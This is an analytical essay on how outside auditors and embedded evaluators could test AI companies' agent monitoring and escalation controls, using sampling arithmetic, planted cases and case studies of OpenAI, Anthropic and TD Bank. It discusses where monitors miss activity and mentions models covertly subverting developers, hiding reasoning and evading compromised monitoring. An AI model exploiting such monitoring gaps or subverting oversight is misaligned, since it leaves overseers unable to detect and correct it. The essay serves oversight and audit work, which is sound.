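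Some findings are also too sensitive to publish in full. A precise description of what a monitor misses would help an attacker and could end up in later models' training data. Summary figures are less dangerous, particularly when they combine several stages. But a company may cut a passage because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing, and someone reading only the summary can't tell which. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. The terms of the OpenAI exercise did not give the evaluators that freedom.

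### Unannounced and repeated tests

Some of these problems would be smaller if outsiders ran tests repeatedly and without warning. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, held at times the evaluator chooses, as one option for timing. They recommend that assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

An outside evaluator could prepare a set of planted cases, keep them from the monitoring team, and introduce them at random times over several months. Two or three people at the company would know the schedule so that they could step in before a drill caused a costly shutdown. Before the period began, the evaluator would deposit a sealed list of the cases and dates with a third party so that no one could quietly drop the failures later. The evaluator would then follow each case through the system and record where it stopped and how long it took.

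Reviewers could not prepare for unannounced tests, so the results would be closer to their everyday performance. The company could still run its own announced tests, and a large gap between the two sets of results would suggest that the announced ones overstated performance. Repeating the unannounced tests from March to August would also provide evidence of operating effectiveness across that period, which a single visit in June could not. After a repair, the evaluator could plant a similar case to check that the repair worked, which nobody outside OpenAI had done when the October summary appeared.

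Regular tests would be especially good at revealing that a safeguard had stopped running. When Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors' conversations, the list of flags was empty, just as it would have been if there had been nothing to flag. A planted case that should have appeared on the list would have shown which was true. Suppose an evaluator plants one case a week in a system that normally catches 80 per cent of them. Three misses in a row would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), so an outage would be obvious within about three weeks. In a system that normally caught 40 per cent, three misses in a row would happen by chance about a fifth of the time, so they would be weak evidence of an outage. To detect outages, an evaluator should therefore use easy cases, which a working system almost always catches, and save the hard ones for measuring how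 well the system works.

Unannounced testing would not make the cases more realistic and would do little about sensitive findings, though regular summary figures would at least let outsiders see whether a company was improving. The tests would also take up reviewers' time. Anthropic's staff read about 50 flagged transcripts a week, so five planted cases that reached them would make up a tenth of their reading. Since a precise estimate needs many cases, an evaluator would probably do better to test the automated stages in bulk and let only a few cases reach a person.

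## Testing a sample of records

Planted cases show how a monitoring system handles events that testers made up. To find out how it handled real ones, an auditor has to check the company's records. Nobody could read them all, since Anthropic's monitors alone flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Auditors therefore test a sample and use the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

### Asking, watching, inspecting and repeating

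Auditors have four main ways to test whether a control operated effectively: inquiry, observation, inspection of records, and re-performance. At an AI company, they could apply these to the monitoring log, which should show what each agent did and how the monitor rated it, and to the escalation queue, which lists the flagged events that a person has handled or still needs to handle.

Inquiry means asking the people who do the work. An auditor might ask an engineer which platforms send records to the log and who would notice if one of them stopped, or ask a reviewer when she last halted an agent. The answers help the auditor decide where to look, but they are weak evidence on their own, because employees often describe the written procedure rather than what they actually do. Employees may also withhold information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood,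 Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible reasons, including fear of retaliation, worries about confidentiality agreements, and pay that depends on the company's success.

Observation means watching the work happen. The auditor could ask an engineer to start an agent, check that its actions appear in the log, and then sit beside a reviewer for a morning as she works through the queue. Following one event from start to finish is called a walkthrough. It can reveal steps that nobody mentioned in the interviews, but it covers only the hours the auditor was there, and people tend to be more careful when watched.

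The auditor can use records to check what happened months earlier. She might pick a flag from April and look for the monitor's output, the ticket it produced, the reviewer's name and decision, and when the agent lost its access. She would also check that the reviewer had permission to halt agents in April, since he may not have received it until June. However, a ticket marked "reviewed" doesn't show that anybody read the transcript, because somebody can close a ticket in a second without reading it.

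Re-performance addresses this by doing the work again. For the log, the auditor runs the monitor on a stored transcript from April and compares the new rating with the old one. This works only if the company kept the version of the monitor it used then, with its instructions and thresholds. AI models can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor has to decide beforehand how much disagreement to accept. For the queue, she gives the transcript to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided. She can't halt the agent from April again, but she can calculate the response time from the original timestamps instead of copying it from the company's dashboard.

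A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers only the design of controls, so an accountant can rely mostly on interviews, documents and a walkthrough. For a Type 2 report, the accountant has to test records from throughout the period it covers. Suppose a company connected its coding platform to its monitor on 30 June. A Type 1 report dated that day could be entirely favourable, while a Type 2 report covering March to August should disclose that the platform went unmonitored for four months.

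AI companies advertise SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, an information security standard, but these don't necessarily cover agent monitoring. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside assurance at these companies covers organisational controls in general or compliance with safety frameworks. Before relying on a SOC 2 report, a reader would have to check whether its description of scope includes agent monitoring.

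### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose a company promises that a person will look at every serious flag within 30 minutes, but misses this deadline for a fraction *p* of them. If an auditor picks one record at random, the chance that it shows the deadline was met is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random records all show this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At a failure rate of 5 per cent, the chance of 59 clean records in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. At any higher failure rate it is smaller still. So if an auditor tests 59 records and finds no failures, she can rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. With 58 records the chance would be 5.1 per cent, which is why the number is 59. Stricter claims need much larger samples:

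| Failure rate to rule out | Clean records needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For low failure rates, the sample needed is roughly three divided by the rate. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 records are as informative for a log of a million flags as for one of ten thousand.

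If the auditor allows for one failure, she needs 93 records to rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent. She should settle the sample size and the permitted number of failures before she starts, because if she keeps adding records, she will eventually get a result that looks acceptable.

The formula also requires a random sample from the whole period. If the reviewers' alerts stopped working for one week between March and August, leaving about 3.8 per cent of flags unanswered, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of those flags about 90 per cent of the time. If the company instead supplied 59 records from a week it chose, the auditor would probably see nothing wrong.

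A 5 per cent limit may be strict enough for the 1,300 or so transcripts that Anthropic's staff would read in six months at 50 a week, but it would be useless for the transcripts that the company's filters discard. If the filters wrongly discarded 5 per cent of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, they would remove about 5,000 serious cases every week. To show that the number was below ten a week, an auditor would need a sample of nearly 30,000 transcripts with no wrongly discarded cases, which Anthropic's reviewers would take more than eleven years to read at their usual pace.

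Sampling therefore works best for steps that people or software carry out often and that leave a clear record, such as responding to a flag in time. It is poor at finding rare events that the monitor missed, and planted cases measure those misses better. An auditor is more likely to find such events if she looks at the discarded transcripts that the monitor rated most suspicious, or at agents with unusually broad permissions. But that sample is no longer random, so she can't use the formula and should report those results separately.

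### Activity that never entered the log

Before sampling, an auditor has to test population completeness, which means checking whether the set of records she will sample from covers everything that happened. If a platform stopped sending records for a week, the log would contain nothing from that week, and every record in a sample of 59, or even 59,000, could still be clean.

To check whether sessions are missing from the log, the auditor has to start from other traces that agents leave, such as changes to the company's code, passwords and keys issued to them, and charges for model use. She could take 59 code changes made by agents and look for the session that produced each one. If all 59 sessions are in the log, she can use the earlier arithmetic to rule out that 5 per cent or more of such changes came from unlogged sessions. Tracing logged sessions to the code would show only that the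 logged sessions were real. She could also count each platform's records for each day and compare the totals with records of computing use. The count takes a few minutes and would reveal most outages.

The list of platforms may be incomplete. Internal auditors keep an inventory, called an audit universe, of every process and system they might examine. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. A developer typically runs many versions of its models at once, and some internal tools have broader permissions than the public product.

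A safeguard can miss much more activity than a sample suggests if the sample comes only from the activity it covers. If it covers a share *c* of all activity and fails at a rate *p* within that share, it misses (1 − *c*) + *cp* of the total. The outside evaluators at OpenAI estimated that between about 75 and 94 per cent of the relevant internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. If an auditor drew 59 records from that part and found no failures, they could put *p* below 5 per cent, but the safeguard might still miss up to 29 per cent of all the relevant traffic at the lower estimate of coverage, or 11 per cent at the higher one.

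Records can also disappear before the auditor arrives. As an example of an audit finding, Gomez and colleagues imagine a company whose routine deletion purged important data before an investigation. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for, say, 90 days. That might be enough for an investigator who starts promptly, but an auditor who came in September to test the period since March would find half of the flagged sessions already deleted. Either the company has to keep records longer or the auditor has to collect her sample throughout the period.

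### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

American banks must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the government. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the country, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. According to the Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank intentionally excluded most cheques, all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries wages and bill payments) and many other types of transaction from its automated monitoring. As a result, 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024.

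An auditor who sampled 59 alerts from this system could have found that staff had handled them all perfectly, but she would have learned about only 8 per cent of the bank's activity. If she had instead taken transactions from the bank's ledger and looked for each one in the monitoring system, she would have found almost immediately that many were missing.

People inside the bank knew that the monitoring was inadequate. *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a press release from the IRS, the US tax agency that helped investigate the case, describes a programme with elements that "appeared adequate on paper". Federal regulators and the bank's own internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring, but senior executives insisted that the budget not rise from year to year, and the bank postponed or cancelled improvements.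 It added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to 2022, even as it introduced new products. The OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, also found deficiencies in the bank's independent testing. The bank neither admitted nor denied this finding.

Two other details in the IRS release are relevant to auditing an escalation queue. The bank told branches to stop filing internal reports about certain suspicious customers, so anyone who sampled the reports would have seen fewer problems than the branch staff did. The bank also let more than $5 billion move through accounts after it had decided to close them. An auditor who inspected only the decisions would have thought this control worked. At an AI company, an auditor would need to check that an agent's access ended after a reviewer ordered it cut off.

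Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. The bank agreed to pay over $1.8 billion and to accept an independent monitor for three years. Under its settlement with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, an independent consultant will also search past transactions for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported. This amounts to re-performing the control on all the transactions instead of a sample. The consultant can do this because a bank can't make a transfer without recording it in its ledger, even if nobody monitors the transfer. An AI company that failed to log an agent's actions might have no equivalent record to search.

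The comparison is imperfect because TD Bank left out these transactions deliberately, while the gaps reported at AI companies seem mostly to have been mistakes. But a sample drawn only from monitored activity would look the same either way.

### When the audit itself is in doubt

All of this assumes that the auditor actually does the tests. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (March 2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. In *Delve*, a post accompanied by leaked documents, the anonymous writer deepdelver alleges that the company hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place.

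Delve has disputed parts of these allegations, according to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*. The article described the situation as still unfolding and said such practices are probably not the norm.

If evidence of this kind were fabricated, an auditor who inspected the records would just be inspecting the fabrications. Observation and re-performance would be harder to fake, since the auditor would be watching the live system or producing the result herself. But a customer sees only the finished report, and can't tell from a phrase such as "no exceptions noted" which method the auditor used.

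Customers can still look for results that are implausibly good. Mondaq suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make readers curious. Suppose an auditor tests 59 records at each of 20 companies, and the control fails 1 per cent of the time at each. The chance that one company's sample is clean is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55 per cent, but the chance that all 20 are clean is less than one in 100,000. An auditor who never finds an exception at any client either has unusually reliable clients or is not testing thoroughly.

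The market for AI audits could create similar pressures without any fraud. There are few frontier developers, and Homewood and colleagues point out that a small audit firm may depend heavily on one large client and be reluctant to disappoint it. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards including disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee the auditors. The United States has had such a body for the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

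### Who could audit AI companies, and at what cost

Homewood and colleagues propose that outside reviewers should check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. After comparing several types of firm, they suggest that a big accountancy firm lead the review and work with an evaluation organisation such as METR. The big accountancy firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling sensitive information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations know a great deal about frontier AI, but at the time had never conducted a compliance review.

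The reviewers would first turn the framework's promises into testable controls. In one of the paper's examples, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) must stay accurate after the model's release. The controls for this include naming two people to watch over the safety case, keeping an escalation protocol for the engineer on call, and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewers would then test a random selection of the controls for each objective.

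How much reviewers could learn would depend on their access. In the lightest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accountancy firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and other high-level documents, and the company announces that a review took place. This would not test operating effectiveness. A more ambitious annual review would add staff interviews and internal documents, including request tickets and escalation threads, so the reviewers could inspect at least part of the escalation queue. Only the most comprehensive version includes system logs, monitoring dashboards and live tests. Homewood and colleagues consider the two lighter versions within reach of leading companies undertaking their first review, so early reviews might well not examine the monitoring log.

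Homewood and colleagues note that fees for these reviews rise with the time spent and that lawyers, managers and engineers would have to take part, but they don't estimate the cost. There is also a security risk. They cite an Amazon Web Services insider who spotted a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to get into data held by the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce this risk by recording which files reviewers open and by keeping the most sensitive material in supervised rooms.

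Brundage and colleagues estimate costs, but say the estimates have very high uncertainty. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much she must take on trust.

| Level | Auditors and duration | Access relevant to monitoring | Estimated cost | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One evaluation organisation or small team; weeks to a few months | Written statements, some interviews, limited documents on one system | $300,000–600,000 | Differences between documents and practice |
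| 2, moderate | Accredited organisation, perhaps with specialists; several months | Samples of training and testing logs, escalation logs, past incidents, interviews across teams | $1 million or more | Problems in systems that nobody sampled |
| 3, high | Several accredited auditors; several years | Any system, process or decision; detailed logs; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception using compromised monitoring |
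| 4, very high | Independent teams, probably with government involvement; continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A level 1 auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her. At level 2 she can compare the escalation log with the policy to see whether staff followed it in the areas she examines. But she still assumes that those areas are representative and that the company isn't deceiving her, so records that left out an entire platform could mislead her. Auditors could test whether records are complete across the whole company only at level 3, which Brundage and colleagues thought might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

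Those prices don't include engineering that a company might need to do before the audit. If a developer's agents run on a dozen platforms with different logs, putting the records into a form that auditors can sample could cost more than the audit.

Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit department that is separate from the teams it examines and reports directly to the board. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on the company's largest risks for the board to approve. In the paper's illustrative plan, auditors spend 80 days on the company's ability to respond to incidents and 100 days each on tests of dangerous capabilities and on the classifiers that block harmful output. The department would audit high-risk areas at least once a year, and could carry out a narrower review in six to eight weeks if something unexpected happened.

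Internal auditors could work with raw logs without taking them outside the company's security perimeter, which makes it easier to grant them deep access. Gomez and colleagues favour having an employee as chief audit executive, who brings in outside specialists when necessary. They are also interested in continuous auditing, in which software tests controls as they operate. For some controls, this could replace sampling. For example, a program can check the response time of every escalation, instead of auditors inferring the failure rate from a sample of 59. The auditors could save their samples for questions that require judgement, such as whether the reviewer made a sensible decision. Someone would also have to check the program, and detecting activity that was never logged would be as difficult for it as for a human auditor.

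Outsiders may reasonably distrust internal audit because the company is checking itself. Another worry is that the company won't fix the problems its auditors find, as happened at TD Bank. To benefit from internal audit, outsiders would need to know what the auditors found and what the board did about it. An outside reviewer could check this with fairly little effort by reading past findings and testing whether the company made the fixes it promised.

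### Following the procedure and getting results

A company might follow its procedures perfectly and still have a monitor that misses most of what it should catch. Homewood and colleagues accept this limitation and separate compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks.

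When Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews. A reviewer comparing Anthropic's conduct with its Responsible Scaling Policy could criticise the company only for breaking a promise in the policy. Some passages were impossible to break. For instance, the policy stated that Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions, so the company would comply whether or not it consulted anyone. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy, so a review today would use a different set of promises. A favourable result might mean that the company had become more careful or that it had promised less.

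The objection is weaker for control protocols than it first appears, because several known failures, such as Anthropic's inactive contractor filters and its unreviewed January incident, were failures to carry out a procedure. A reviewer who randomly sampled contractor conversations and asked for the filter's decision on each one would probably have found that the filters were off, without having to judge how good they were. A random sample would have been less likely to catch the unreviewed incident, but a count of logged security tests that lacked a reviewer's name might have revealed it.

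Companies can also set minimum results in their procedures. A framework might require staff to run planted cases every month and to repair the system if fewer than 80 per cent reach a reviewer. A compliance reviewer could then inspect the monthly results, repeat one of the tests, and check that staff made repairs after any month below 80 per cent. She still couldn't tell from the records whether the planted cases were realistic or whether 80 per cent was high enough. An adequacy review would address those questions, and METR's criticism of the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports is closer to that kind of review.

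Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer point out any promise that is too vague to test. If the company published a list of these promises with the result, readers could see how much of the framework the reviewer was able to check.

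## Evaluators working inside the company and the staff they speak to

An auditor who asks for a sample of records depends on the company to find them and hand them over. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to some of its internal systems, so she can look for some of the evidence herself. She might watch the monitor rate an agent's actions as they happen, or trace a flag from the log to the person who handled it. She can also ask staff about things no document covers, such as what reviewers do when the queue gets too long.

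### What on-site access adds

Outside testers have mostly examined models without working inside the companies that build them. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests for GPT-5 included hacking, deception and long unsupervised work. But Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

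Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This would cover infrastructure, people and documents, and an evaluator can learn most by combining them. For example, a company might have a written procedure under which every reviewer can halt an agent. The evaluator could check the permission settings, find that two reviewers can't, and ask them what they do when they see something alarming. They might call a colleague, which would make the response slower than under the written procedure, or they might never have noticed that they couldn't halt the agent.

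A company can also show sensitive material more safely on its own premises. Channel NewsAsia reports that during the three-week exercise at OpenAI in summer 2026, the researchers from METR and Redwood had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. In return, they could study internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. But escorts may notice whom the evaluator talks to, and staff who know this may say less.

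An evaluator on site can more easily follow up an unexpected finding, if the terms of her access allow it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant any further access she requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell her that reason. She could also start work sooner after an incident because she would already know the systems.

Inspectors work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In the United States they generally work for the government, which decides what they inspect. AI companies have so far chosen their own evaluators and negotiated terms with them, and those terms largely determine what an evaluator can find out and tell the public.

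### The September pledges and the agreements that followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did. He called them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising independent evaluators employee-like access too. According to Reuters, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Both companies also accepted independent assessment when they signed the White House accord at the end of the month.

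Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators will observe training, speak with staff, and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. When Anthropic named Faculty, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings.

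OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms at length. The table gives METR two rows because OpenAI plans two assessments with it.

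| Assessor | Question | Extent | Access | Publication | Examines monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, selected staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information | In part |
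| METR: alignment | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its tests and monitors may have missed? | One training run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records for that run | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information | Indirectly |
| METR: monitoring | How well do OpenAI's monitors work? | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Yes |
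| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, approved staff | No public results about internal-only models | No |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Continuing work alongside training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Monitors training itself |

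Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run, so it can investigate whatever looks most worrying. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR wanted. METR's October proposal was for a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. If the worst behaviour occurred in a smaller run, METR would not see it in this first phase.

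Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to debug training and improve safety. That may well make the models safer, but thezvi compares it to contract work.

### Whether the assessors will check OpenAI's practices

In thezvi's view, none of the four organisations will do an embedded evaluator's main job, which is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In September, Amodei had described the purpose of embedded evaluators in much the same way. The criticism is mostly right about the first phase, but some of the planned work comes closer to such a check than thezvi acknowledges.

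Apollo's assessment is the best test of the criticism because it has the broadest questions. It covers four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

To assess the third claim, Apollo will need records of internal use and will have to consider how complete they are. The summer exercise suggested that up to a quarter of the relevant traffic fell outside OpenAI's monitoring. If so, a search of monitored traffic could not rule out attempts in the rest. The fourth claim concerns whether a monitor could recognise bad behaviour. Neither claim requires Apollo to find out whether a person reviewed the flags, had the authority to halt the agent, and halted it in time.

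OpenAI says it sends more serious cases to human review within 30 minutes. An evaluator could easily check this by taking a random sample of serious flags and comparing when each was raised with when somebody opened it. Apollo might have the necessary records, since its access covers monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. But response times aren't among the four agreed claims, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, states that access extends only to those claims and to particular models and periods.

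METR's alignment assessment might uncover behaviour that the monitors missed. This would be evidence about the monitors but would not show whether staff followed the escalation procedure. METR's second assessment could examine that procedure if the two sides agree to include it in the scope. For Transluce's follow-on work in 2027, OpenAI intends to share information about how test results affect its decisions to release models, which could allow an evaluator to find out whether OpenAI acts on its own tests.

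The November agreements also barely cover agents' permissions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: monitoring, the security controls and permissions that limit what agents can do, and alignment. The summer exercise examined permissions and found a weakness in the limits on OpenAI's coding agents. A new assessment of permissions could have checked OpenAI's repairs.

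OpenAI has described these agreements as a first phase focused on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. Those priorities are reasonable, since an evaluator who checked only the monitoring procedure would not notice models learning to hide their reasoning. Still, a favourable report from Apollo would not be an audit of OpenAI's control protocol.

### Apollo's terms in detail

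If all six people work full time for four months, Apollo will put in about 24 person-months. METR and Redwood's summer exercise took two researchers three weeks, or less than one and a half person-months. Apollo should therefore be able to investigate in much more depth, but only for a fixed period, so its findings would not cover a monitor that failed the week after Apollo left.

Apollo did not give a start date when it announced the pilot. If the four months began at the signing, the pilot would end in mid-March 2027. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. The second will matter more for judging OpenAI's monitoring. Each report will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

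OpenAI can restrict what Apollo learns. It may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

Under a separate rule, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is limited because a finding can be both confidential and unfavourable, as a description of a monitor's blind spot would be. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which the researchers in the summer exercise could not do.

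Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody with the authority to stop an agent was on duty at weekends in August. Apollo could look for that month's duty rota and permission settings, and if they support the engineer's account, it can publish the finding based on those records. If it can't get them, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the account is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

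Such a rule makes sense because the engineer may be wrong or may know about only one team. A formal statement, unlike an employee's remark, also commits the company, so outsiders can hold OpenAI to it if contrary evidence emerges. Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to answer.

But whenever Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation, OpenAI will learn what Apollo has heard. If OpenAI approved only three people to discuss weekend cover, it could probably guess who had spoken. Apollo could make this harder by drawing up a long list of routine facts before the interviews began and asking for attestations on all of them, so that a request would not reveal that anyone had complained.

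Readers will also have to interpret refusals. OpenAI might decline to attest to a statement because it is false, because it is true but confidential, or because nobody can confirm it quickly. Readers would learn much more if Apollo named the subject of each refusal and OpenAI's reason for it than if it wrote only that "OpenAI declined some attestations."

Apollo Research argues more generally for publishing conclusions without all the evidence. If a developer can't reveal sensitive details of its training, an outsider can review them and report only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible. This works if readers trust the outsider's judgement and know that it saw enough. The rules on withholding, redaction and attestation all limit how far readers can check this, so they will rely heavily on how fully Apollo describes the limits of its review.

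### Staff testimony as evidence

An employee's statement is most useful when an evaluator can check it. "We stopped reading the overnight flags in May" is much stronger evidence than "We review everything promptly", because an employee has little reason to invent it and the evaluator can look at the records for May. It is therefore better to ask about particular events ("What happened with the last agent you halted?") than about general practice ("Can you halt agents?").

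Evaluators can also ask people in different jobs the same question. If a manager says a response takes 30 minutes and the engineers on duty say it takes an afternoon, the evaluators have found a discrepancy to investigate.

Who chooses the interviewees affects whether an evaluator hears about a failed safeguard. Suppose one employee in 20 knows about the failure, and she interviews ten employees at random. The chance that at least one knows is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Her chance of hearing about it falls to about 22 per cent if only half of those who know would tell her, and to about 10 per cent if only one in five would. These numbers are invented, but they show how little she can conclude when nobody mentions a problem. She would do better to pick people whose jobs would expose them to the failure, such as everyone on duty during the month she is examining. If the company picks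 the interviewees, it can leave those people out, perhaps unintentionally.

Internal messages would help evaluators check what staff remember. According to thezvi, OpenAI's assessors have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Messages sent during an outage may show who noticed it, what they thought the cause was and how long they waited, and they were written before anyone had a reason to change their account. A company has legitimate reasons to restrict access, since the same channels contain trade secrets and personal conversations. But it could open only the channels where staff handle alerts and incidents.

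### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* gives the company's first explanation, that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Some of the work involved an external organisation that evaluates AI models.

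Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

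Balesni said that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denied doing so. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

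OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns. They declined to discuss details because they generally keep employment matters private. They also said that OpenAI remained committed to embedded assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

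The public statements don't settle which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it couldn't disclose without revealing confidential information or invading the researchers' privacy. It had tolerated some public criticism. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But if his account is accurate, he didn't know which of his conversations with METR were unacceptable to OpenAI, so his former colleagues were unlikely to know either.

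This uncertainty could discourage staff from speaking even if the dismissals were justified. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. An employee who half believes her might still answer an assessor's direct questions but stop volunteering information, and the assessor would probably not notice. The effect on the November assessments is hard to estimate, because staff who have become more cautious are unlikely to say so.

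OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without reopening the case. It could tell every approved employee in writing what they may discuss with assessors, and promise not to punish them for anything they say within those limits. It could also let assessors choose some of their interviewees and interview staff without a manager present. More than 200 researchers, including neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, one of which is protection from retaliation.

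All three dismissed researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. As thezvi reports, Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the assessors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support them on this point, since employees don't normally need approval for each colleague they speak to.

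### Payment and other business

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Paying an auditor is normal, but the two companies also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025. The evaluators' letter argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. If Faculty published a damaging report, Accenture might lose more from the wider partnership than from the evaluation contract. This doesn't mean Faculty will be lenient with Anthropic, but readers would more easily trust a firm with less at stake.

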